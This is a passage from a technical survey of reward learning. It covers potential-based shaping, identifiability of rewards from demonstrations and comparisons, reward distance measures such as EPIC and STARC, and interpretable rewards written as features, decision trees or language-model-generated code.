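| Wait at A | 0 | 0 |
| Wait at B | 0 | $0.9\times 5 - 5 = -0.5$ |
| B back to A | 0 | $-5$ |

The agent's best behaviour is the same under the shaped reward, even though the shaped column makes B look desirable and the goal look like a punishment. The return from A is $4.5 + 0.9\times(-4) = 0.9$, as it was under the original reward. Once at B, the agent still does best to go on to the goal, because that returns $-4$ and waiting at B forever returns $-5$. Stepping back and forth between A and B gains nothing, since each round trip from A earns $4.5 - 0.9\times 5 = 0$.

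The same cancellation happens on every path. The potential of each state the agent passes through enters the sum once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, with the same discount both times. Only the starting state's potential is left:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Potential-based shaping never changes which of two policies is better, whatever the dynamics, because the agent's choices don't affect where it starts. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold.

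Different feature weights can also fit the same behaviour. The coffee robot has weights of 10 per delivery, −4 per spill and −0.1 per second. Suppose we add a fourth feature that counts the cups it picks up, and the robot eventually delivers or spills every one of them. Giving each carried cup a potential of 3 changes the weights to 3 per pick-up, 7 per delivery and −7 per spill. A delivered cup still gains 10 points in total, and a spilled cup still loses 4 points. But dividing the spill weight by the time weight now suggests that the robot would accept a delay of 70 seconds to avoid a spill, where the original weights gave 40. The two versions agree when the reader compares complete plans, because a plan with one more spill and the same number of deliveries also has one more pick-up, which adds back 3 points.

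### Features that always occur together

Suppose a researcher infers a reward function from records in which every parcel reached the right desk while its recipient was sitting there. The reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 when the parcel reaches the right desk, and the second is 1 when the recipient is present. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give every recorded delivery a reward of 2, as does any other pair that adds up to 2. More records of the same kind would not help the researcher choose between them.

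A single delivery to an empty desk distinguishes the three pairs of weights, because it earns 2 points under the first, 1 under the second and none under the third. A robot with the weights (2, 0) would leave the parcel at the desk and go, while a robot with (0, 2) would carry it around the building looking for its owner.

When several reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well, the one the algorithm returns depends on details unrelated to the demonstrator, such as the starting weights and the penalty used in training. If two features have equal totals on every trajectory the algorithm considers, their gradients are also equal, so training changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1), and weights that start at (1, −1) end at (2, 0). A penalty on the squares of the weights favours (1, 1), whereas a penalty on their absolute values is the same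 for both results. A reader who sees two equal weights may conclude that the demonstrator cared equally about both features, but the demonstrations contain no evidence either way. Neural networks can rely on spurious features for the same reason.

### The assumed rationality of the demonstrator

All these ambiguities exist even if the demonstrator acts perfectly. People don't act perfectly, so a researcher inferring their values has to assume something about how those values lead to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this link the planner. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains a person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

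Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner turns that reward into that policy. The usual remedy in such cases is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description, and argue that it does not help:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code. Any pair that fits the behaviour therefore needs a program nearly as long as the shortest one for the policy itself, or longer.
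2. A few extra instructions turn the policy into one of three absurd pairs. The person has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs this policy; or gets a point for each action they in fact take and greedily picks the highest immediate reward; or loses a point for each such action and picks the lowest.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A realistic account of a person would be longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. People's arbitrary first numbers influence what they will pay for goods, for example, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine.

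Every explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. Someone who steers the delivery robot around people may value safety and plan well, or may want collisions and plan so badly that they always achieve the reverse of what they want. Reversing both the reward and the planning adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes them.

The first three steps are theorems, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the fourth as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. Watching the person in more environments need not resolve this ambiguity, since a strange planner can behave strangely in all of them. People often agree when they infer each other's wishes, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain by arguing that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these did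 not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough.

In practice, researchers usually assume that people choose better actions more often. This rules out the absurd pairs, but the learned reward can still be wrong if the assumption is wrong enough. Skalse and Abate work out how much error is tolerable for three standard models. If the researcher assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, their theorems allow no deviation. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its long-run value. A researcher who assumes this model can be wrong about the amount of noise, because that only rescales the reward. The learned reward also still gives the right best policy if the real demonstrator takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. In the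 third model, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, and the researcher can similarly be wrong about the size of the bonus.

All three are very sensitive to errors about the dynamics or the discount factor. In the chain, for example, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original only at a discount factor of 0.9. If the true discount factor is below 0.875, the total penalty for waiting at B forever falls below 4, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to stop at B. If the potential at B is 12 instead of 5, this already happens at a true discount factor of 0.89.

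### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains for each common kind of data, given unlimited data and a correct model of how it arose. For every kind, the rewards of impossible moves also remain undetermined.

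| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Actions of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of a noisily optimal demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
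| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least the same shaping as for noisy comparisons, and positive rescaling |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least positive rescaling, and more in some tasks |

The second row includes an ambiguity that appears when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in twenty. A reward of 1 for every attempt to move forward has the same expected value as a reward of 0 for moving and 20 for slipping, because $0.05\times 20 = 1$. The second version seems to reward the robot for slipping, but no demonstration in that building can rule it out. The two versions would have different expected values if the wheels slipped more or less often.

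A demonstrator's mistakes are informative because their rate shows how close the options are in value. In the two-route example, where a delivery is worth 10 points, a person who always takes the corridor could have any penalty for nearness above about 0.81, whether 1 or 1,000. If the maximum entropy model is right, a person who takes it nine times in ten has a penalty of about 2.1. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference relies on the exact form of the noise, which real people are unlikely to follow.

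Short clips can also help distinguish a shaped reward from the original. On the chain, a judge comparing the step from A to B with the step from B to the goal should prefer the second under the original reward and the first under the shaped one. Comparing complete runs from A would never reveal the difference. Comparing short clips works only if the judge scores each clip by what happens in it. If people also give credit for progress towards a goal, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors may have done, their judgements already contain shaping.

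For the noisy demonstrators in the table, the remaining ambiguity never affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. An engineer training an agent for the same environment can ignore these differences, but they matter to anyone interpreting the reward or using it under different dynamics.

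### Learning from several demonstrators

Observing several experts can remove some of the ambiguity if they share a reward function but act under different dynamics or discount the future differently. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With one expert, the researcher can pick any long-run value for each state and find a reward that produces those values and the observed policy, which leaves as many free numbers as there are states. A second expert adds another set of unknown values, but also a second set of equations that the same reward has to satisfy.

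The researcher stacks the two experts' transition matrices for all actions into one large matrix and computes its rank, which counts the independent constraints the equations impose. The data fix the reward up to an added constant exactly when the rank is $2|S| - 1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. On the chain, the shaped reward would make waiting at B the better choice for someone who discounts at 0.8, so if that person still usually walks from B to the goal, this would be evidence against the shaped reward.

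Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features makes it easier to identify, provided that no feature is a fixed combination of the others at every step. A list that included time in both seconds and minutes would fail this requirement. In some tasks, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. If part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, like the weather, we cannot tell from people's behaviour whether they like it.

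### Comparing rewards despite the ambiguity

A researcher who knows the true reward, as in a simulated test, may want to measure how far a learned reward is from it without counting harmless differences. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. Its first step converts each reward function to a standard form that removes shaping. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC as part of a training objective, gives the formula as

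$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and $A$ is a random action. A potential at B raises the reward for entering B and lowers the average reward for leaving it. The formula adds that average back with the same discount, so the two effects cancel. If the three states of the chain are equally likely, both the original and the shaped reward come out at 0.2 for the step to B and about 0.57 for the step to the goal.

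The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and converts it into the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change it. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well the resulting policies performed.

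However, the averages in the formula include impossible moves, such as a jump from A straight to the goal in the chain. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward can be badly wrong about such moves, because they never appeared in its training data, and that these errors distort the distance. Their alternative partly accounts for the dynamics.

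Skalse and Abate describe a family of distances called STARC that uses the actual dynamics throughout. One way to compute them starts with any fixed policy $\pi$ and the long-run values $V^\pi$ of the states under it:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

If $\pi$ walks straight to the goal, both versions of the chain's reward become 0 for each forward step, −0.09 for waiting at A, −0.1 for waiting at B and −0.19 for stepping back. Each value is now what the agent loses by making that move instead of walking on, which is easier to interpret than 4.5 and −4. Dividing the list of values by its Euclidean length removes the scale, and half the distance between two lists scaled this way lies between 0 and 1.

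STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss, so a small distance guarantees that little can go wrong, and a large one that some choice between policies would go badly. EPIC gives only the upper bound. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. However, a STARC distance applies only to one environment and one discount factor.

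### Choosing the most readable version

These distances show whether a learned reward matches a known one. But people usually learn a reward because they don't have the true one to compare it with, so somebody has to read the learned reward instead. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) make this easier by looking for the clearest of many equivalent reward functions. Their method searches over potential functions, represented by a table or a small neural network, for the one that minimises a chosen objective. One objective favours sparse rewards, with values close to zero on most moves, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. They suggest showing the reader the best result under each. The method needs only the reward function's outputs, so it works for any kind of model.

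They first tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a single square. They disguised this reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. The method recovered a reward close to the original from each disguised version, and it also did so when the original rewarded a diagonal path to the goal.

The clearest version need not be the one the designer wrote, though. On the chain, the absolute rewards of the five moves add up to 14 in the shaped version, 1 in the original, and 0.38 in the version that penalises only waiting and stepping back. Minimising the sparsity cost would therefore select "don't dawdle" over "reach the goal", even though the original has fewer non-zero entries. In a large grid, hundreds of small penalties would add up, which may be why the original did well there. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who took either as the demonstrator's motive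 would be guessing.

The results with learned rewards were less encouraging. Jenner and Gleave trained rewards on simulated comparisons and demonstrations in the same grids, and most still looked like noise after simplification. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer than the learned ones but still noisy. When the researchers disguised the true mountain-car reward with simple shaping, the method returned a clean curve, so the noise left in the learned rewards is probably real error rather than shaping, which is useful to know before deployment. The plots are the only evidence for readability, as the researchers did not test whether people understood them better.

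Even when two rewards are equivalent, an agent trained on the original may end up with a different policy from one trained on the simplified version, because shaping can make a task much easier or harder to learn.

### Asking about features the demonstrations leave open

Rearranging a learned reward cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot ask for that information. In their example, a person guides a robot arm carrying a coffee cup across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. Standard methods treat the variation as indifference and give the laptop a low weight.

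Merker and colleagues extend the maximum entropy model by giving each feature its own attention level $\beta_i$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, f_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $f_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$. Only the product of attention and weight affects behaviour. If either is zero, the demonstrations look the same, so no amount of the same data can separate inattention from indifference.

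Their method, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, tries to separate them in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. To decide what counts as a lot, it compares this with the variation among simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature and among others who ignore it.
2. It works out which set of neglected features would best explain the pattern. A language model first removes features that people would probably consider irrelevant to the task.
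3. The robot names the features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
4. The algorithm learns from both sets together. It assumes low attention to the named features in the first set and high attention in the second, and the reverse for all other features.

In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup. The features were the cup's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it was. The researchers generated 50,000 trajectories. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. When the demonstrator had ignored the laptop, the person or the cup's angle, the method recovered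 the true reward faster than asking about random features, and came close to a version that knew which feature was missing. Ignoring height mattered less, because demonstrations that attended to the other three features happened to do well on height too. With two ignored features, the advantage remained but varied by pair, and adding four irrelevant objects did not remove it. This was a favourable test, because the simulated demonstrators followed the same formula that the algorithm assumes.

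The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, showed the motion it currently rated best and then asked, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations of each of two tasks in every condition, making 216 in all.

| Robot's request | Change in score | Workload | Participants who preferred it |
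|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Shows its current motion | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only one of the three requests that improved the learned reward, and its advantage over the other two was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$). Workload and preference did not differ significantly between the requests. Some people who preferred to see the motion said it gave them something concrete to correct, but after watching it, people often misjudged which feature was the problem.

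The gain depended on how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted old and new demonstrations equally, the score after naming the feature fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named a feature, since otherwise it has no basis for assuming what the person attended to. On that view, the question helps mainly because it gives the algorithm a basis for interpreting the answer. The improvement is also small on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

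The new demonstrations were less clear than the method assumes. People who were told that the robot was unsure about distance to a person kept about the same average distance as those in the other conditions, but the standard deviation between participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 for the plain request. Some apparently thought they were being asked to "show a safe working distance" and others to "stay as far away as possible". The robot's test treats wide variation across demonstrations as a sign of inattention, but these people varied widely on the feature they had been asked to think about. The test could also miss a neglected feature that varies little for other reasons, such as the distance to a laptop that is always in the same far corner.

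The study did not test whether the robot can recognise when a person is truly indifferent to a feature. The researchers told participants at the start that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether a feature matters and only then request demonstrations.

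## Where the features come from, and rewards written as trees or code

Merker and colleagues' robot could ask about the laptop because distance to the laptop was already one of its four features. If people had been steering around a wet patch on the table, the robot could not have named the patch or given it a weight. A feature-based reward can describe a demonstrator's priorities only in terms of its listed features, so what a reader can learn from it depends on how the list was made. Engineers usually write the list, but users can also teach a robot features one at a time, and language models can propose them.

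### Features chosen by hand

Hand-chosen features are still common. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, described a simulated off-road robot's routes by features such as progress, distance to the goal and closeness to a collision. People compared pairs of routes and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". From 350 comparisons, the researchers trained a neural network with one output for the reward and another for the reasons. Adding this reward to the hand-written task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 percent. The reasons help explain people's choices, but the reward still comes from a neural network. Although the two outputs share a layer, the reward need not depend on clearance when the other output is "safe clearance".

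When a relevant feature is missing from the list, its influence on the demonstrator usually shows up in the weights of other features. In the delivery robot's building, a demonstrator who took the corridor nine times in ten appeared to have a penalty of about 2.1 for being near people. Suppose the real penalty is only 1, and the person mostly avoids the lobby because its floor is slippery, which adds a penalty of 1.87 per crossing. Without a feature for the floor, maximum entropy IRL still returns a penalty of 2.1 for people. That estimate fits the record perfectly but overstates the person's concern about people by about a factor of two.

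The error starts to matter when the lobby is empty. The learned reward then predicts an 80 percent chance of taking the lobby, while the demonstrator would still take the corridor 62 percent of the time. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network would not help, because its input would be the same incomplete list of features.

### Features taught by people

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) extended a method from their 2021 conference paper that lets a user add the missing feature. The user provides feature traces, which are movements from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the user starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable.

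The feature should decrease all the way along a trace, so every earlier state ranks above every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to single states instead of whole clips.

A second term in the training objective pushes the feature towards the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. The robot then adds the feature to its weighted sum and learns the weight from demonstrations or corrections.

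The robot also needs to detect when a feature is missing. When someone pushes the arm, the algorithm finds the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot has features only for height and cup angle, and a user shoves the arm sideways, away from the laptop. Height and angle barely change, so a far gentler push would have had the same effect on them. The algorithm's confidence in its feature list is inversely proportional to the difference between the two pushes' squared sizes. If confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

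An expert taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm. Four traces were enough for the arm to accurately learn height above the table or closeness to a laptop. It learned a more complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects, only roughly. The researchers also found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in the data. They gave each network only one or the other, so an engineer still had to choose which one by hand.

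Bobu and colleagues then compared their method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks where the robot lacked one relevant feature, teaching that feature produced a reward closer to the true one, however much data the two methods had. Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features still gave better rewards than the network did, even though the network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. But the advantage was no longer reliable when the robot started with no features and the novices had to teach all of them. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can work out for themselves what the robot is missing.

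A taught feature is also harder to interpret than a measured one, because its value comes from a network with two layers of 64 units and may not match the name the teacher gave it. If a feature named for closeness to the laptop also responds to height, a reader who trusts the name will misread its weight. Bobu and colleagues checked for this by plotting each feature over 10,000 arm positions, which is practical for a feature that depends on location in a room but harder for something like "comfort".

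### Features proposed by language models

A spoken complaint often names the missing feature outright. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user watches a robot carry coffee and says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, then edits the feature list. The method, called FLEX, makes up to three kinds of edit:

1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the current features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it.
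2. **Generalise.** It infers the intention behind the complaint, such as protecting electronics, and broadens existing features to match. Distance to laptops might become distance to any electronic device.
3. **Mask.** It goes through the features one by one and removes those it judges irrelevant.

The complaint affects only the list. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations with the maximum entropy model.

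The experiments scored routes from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. In small grid worlds, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the list lacked a feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX scored consistently higher than the other editing methods across the grid worlds and robot-arm tasks.

With this approach, a missing feature stays missing until the user sees the robot do something wrong. If the robot's path never goes near the laptop, the user has no reason to complain. Masking can also create the problem it is meant to solve. The robot learns weights only for features on the list, so if the language model removes one that matters, further demonstrations cannot bring it back.

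*Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to judge relevance, but the reward is a neural network that takes the robot's state as input. The language model marks which parts of the state matter for a given instruction, and these marks guide the network's training. In simulated tests, this method matched or outperformed a network that received the instruction without the marks, which could easily overfit to spurious correlations. Both methods depend on the language model's predictions of what people usually care about, so they are probably least reliable for users with unusual preferences.

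These methods define the features before the robot learns its reward, whereas other researchers look for features inside language models that already score text. A good list of features can also help a reward transfer to new tasks, but a weighted sum still limits how the features can combine.

### Reward trees

A reward tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a fixed reward. For the coffee robot, the first test might be whether it is carrying a cup. If it is, the next might be whether its speed is at least one metre per second, with a reward of −2 if so and 1 if not. Each end point, called a leaf, corresponds to a rule, such as "if the robot is carrying a cup and moving fast, the reward is −2".

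Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned such trees from comparisons of trajectories. Each test compares one measurement with a threshold. A trajectory's return is the number of time steps it spends in each leaf, multiplied by that leaf's reward and added up. A reward tree is therefore still a weighted sum, but the algorithm chooses the features:

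1. It uses the comparisons to estimate a total score for each trajectory.
2. It divides each score equally among the trajectory's time steps. A leaf's reward is the average over all the steps that fall into it.
3. It adds tests one at a time, each time choosing the measurement and threshold that best separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones.
4. It then removes tests one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between fitting the comparisons and having few leaves.

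The equal division in the second step is simple, but it gives credit to anything that often happens during a successful run. This caused a failure in one of Bewley and Lecue's tasks, in which a simulated car had to drive to a goal. They collected preferences from 62 people and trained agents on the resulting tree. The car sometimes reached the goal, but at other times it drove straight ahead when the goal was behind it.

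The tree showed why. Its first two tests sensibly rewarded being close to the goal. The others penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line and, inside that corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so in most successful runs in the data, the goal lay ahead and the car drove straight to it. The algorithm therefore wrongly treated staying in the corridor as part of the task. Bewley and Lecue suggest fixing this with more varied starting positions or better-balanced data.

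Readers can also trace a leaf's reward back to the judgements that produced it. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) examined a 17-leaf tree for a simulated jet that had to follow another aircraft. The preferences came from a known reward function, so the researchers could check the tree against it. The tree correctly gave a low reward below an altitude of 50. That leaf contained 30 time steps from four trajectories, and in all 49 comparisons with trajectories that reached the neighbouring leaf, the one that stayed higher was preferred. But the lowest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3, so it had not learned that the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20. It also tested some features that the true reward did not use.

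Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the sharp tests with probabilities. At each branching point, a situation $x$ goes left with probability

$$p(x) = \sigma(\beta(w\cdot x + b)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ controls how sharp the test is. The soft reward averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them. Because it changes smoothly with $w$ and $b$, the whole tree can learn from preferences at once, as a neural network does. For a readable reward, Kalra and Brown use only the most probable leaf, which they call the hard output.

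They tried this on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole while staying within 2.4 units of the centre of a track. In the training data the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. The learned tree had only four leaves, and heat maps showed that its tests depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. Nothing in the tree clearly marked the edge of the track.

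Agents trained on the hard output scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When they started near the edge, they averaged 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown call this a silent misalignment, because the reward is wrong but normal tests don't reveal it. Agents trained on a neural-network reward learned from the same data failed in the same way, averaging 20.7. With the tree, however, a person could see the mistake before training an agent.

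### Rewards written as code

A program can express loops, calculations and definitions that would need a very large tree. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used a language model to write reward functions in Python from expert trajectories, without a description of the task. Since gradient descent cannot adjust a program's text, GRACE searches by repeated editing:

1. The language model sees trajectories from an expert and from an agent that acts at random. It writes a first set of programs meant to give high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others.
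2. Each program $r$ receives a fitness score, $E_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r(s)] + E_{\text{other}}[\log(1-D_r(s))]$. Here $D_r(s)$ is the probability that a state came from the expert, calculated from the program's reward and the agent's policy.
3. The algorithm picks programs to edit, favouring those with high fitness. For each one, the language model receives the code, examples of states it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
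4. The fittest programs survive to the next round. After a set number of rounds, usually 100, the best one becomes the reward function.
5. If necessary, a new agent trains on this reward. Its trajectories join the negative examples, which exposes ways of earning reward without behaving like the expert, and the search starts again.

If a correct reward gives an agent too little guidance, the language model can also rewrite it to rise steadily along the expert's trajectories.

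Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and repeated the outer loop ten times. They compared it with GAIL and AIRL, two adversarial methods that learn neural-network rewards, each with 200 expert trajectories. The table gives average returns under the true reward. The GRACE figures come from runs with the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B. Runs with GPT-4o did slightly better on Hopper and slightly worse on the rest.

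| Body | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE had the highest average of the three learning methods on the first three bodies, though its results on Walker and Ant varied widely between runs. On Humanoid, which has the most complicated state, it scored about 9 percent lower than the neural networks. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had difficulty processing the long lists of numbers.

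BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on all 20 levels, with eight expert trajectories per task to GAIL's 2,000. On a level with two doors to open, GRACE had a success rate of 100 percent and GAIL 37 percent. A single GRACE reward that covered many tasks and took the instruction as input reached 92 percent, compared with 95 percent for the true reward and 31 percent for GAIL. In this multi-task search, the language model wrote many new functions in the first ten rounds and then mostly reused them, so the program gradually became a small library of functions.

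Some of GRACE's advantage over GAIL in this comparison may come from better features. GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for the type and colour of each object, while the GAIL network worked from images.

The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones: 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, 8 of running a stopwatch and 8 of pausing one. A single reward function for all three tasks perfectly separated expert states from other states in recordings held out from the search. The researchers then evolved a separate reward for each task and used these rewards to train agents in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone environment.

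The programs can still fail to capture what a task requires. In the two-door level, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In a sorting task, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever it dropped them. Sapora and colleagues note that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, though someone must first notice them.

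### Readable by design or explained afterwards

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where the model itself is readable, from post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training. The survey is mainly about policies, but the distinction also applies to rewards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) takes the post-hoc approach, explaining a neural-network reward with pairs of alternative trajectories and their rewards. Training on these pairs improved the reward predictions of a second neural network, standing in for a human reader, on new trajectories, but the predictions were still imperfect.

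Imperfect predictions of this kind are the main argument for designing rewards to be readable. A person who reads a tree or program is reading the rule that trains the agent, not a post-hoc explanation that could be wrong about it. They can check the rule before training and change a threshold or a line of code if it is wrong.

How much performance is lost by using a tree depends heavily on the task. The table compares trees with neural networks trained on the same preferences. For the jet tasks, the figures are losses from training an agent on the learned reward instead of the true one, as a share of the gap between training on the true reward and acting randomly. A negative loss means the learned reward worked better than the true one. For the digit grids, where each square is a picture of a handwritten digit, the figures are percentages of the best possible return. The last two rows are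 game scores, averaged over the middle half of the results.

| Test | Measure | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet: join a formation | Loss | 12% | 0% |
| Jet: follow another aircraft | Loss | 4% | −3% |
| Jet: land | Loss | 5% | 1.4% |
| Digits 0 to 3 | Return | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | Return | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout (Atari) | Score | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider (Atari) | Score | 64.1 | 254.9 |

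The jet results are from Bewley and colleagues, and the others, which use the hard output, are from Kalra and Brown. The largest loss among the jet tasks came where the true reward was a simple linear function. That may be because a tree can only approximate a slope in steps, although Bewley and colleagues say the pattern needs more testing.

Using a tree reduced performance much more in the Atari games. Soft outputs scored better than hard ones, at up to 29.3 in Breakout and 94.9 in Beam Rider, but still well below the neural network. A soft reward also mixes every leaf, so no single path through the tests explains it, which weakens the argument for using a tree. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards, though easier to read, give the agent too little guidance.

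Even so, the Beam Rider tree revealed a serious error. It gave no reward for the yellow flash that appears when the player destroys an enemy ship, apparently because losing a life also triggers a yellow flash. Agents trained on the tree moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural network did the same, but the researchers could not diagnose the network's problem before training.

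Counting leaves is a poor way to judge whether a tree is readable. Bewley and colleagues consider about 20 leaves small enough to understand as a whole, but Kalra and Brown found a 16-leaf tree for classifying digit images hard to interpret. Bewley's tests are much easier to read because each compares one named measurement with a threshold. Each of the 15 tests in the digit tree applies a weight to every one of an image's 784 pixels, for a total of 11,760 weights.

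How much of a tree a person must read also depends on what they want to know. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 leaves, but any one situation passes through only ten tests, so a person can still explain a single reward. To find that something is missing from the tree, such as the edge of the CartPole track, they have to read all of it.

Rewards written as programs raise the same difficulty. Sapora and colleagues call code inherently interpretable. But *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes the rewards from Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model also writes reward functions, as lacking interpretability. Two of GRACE's published programs show how both views can be reasonable.

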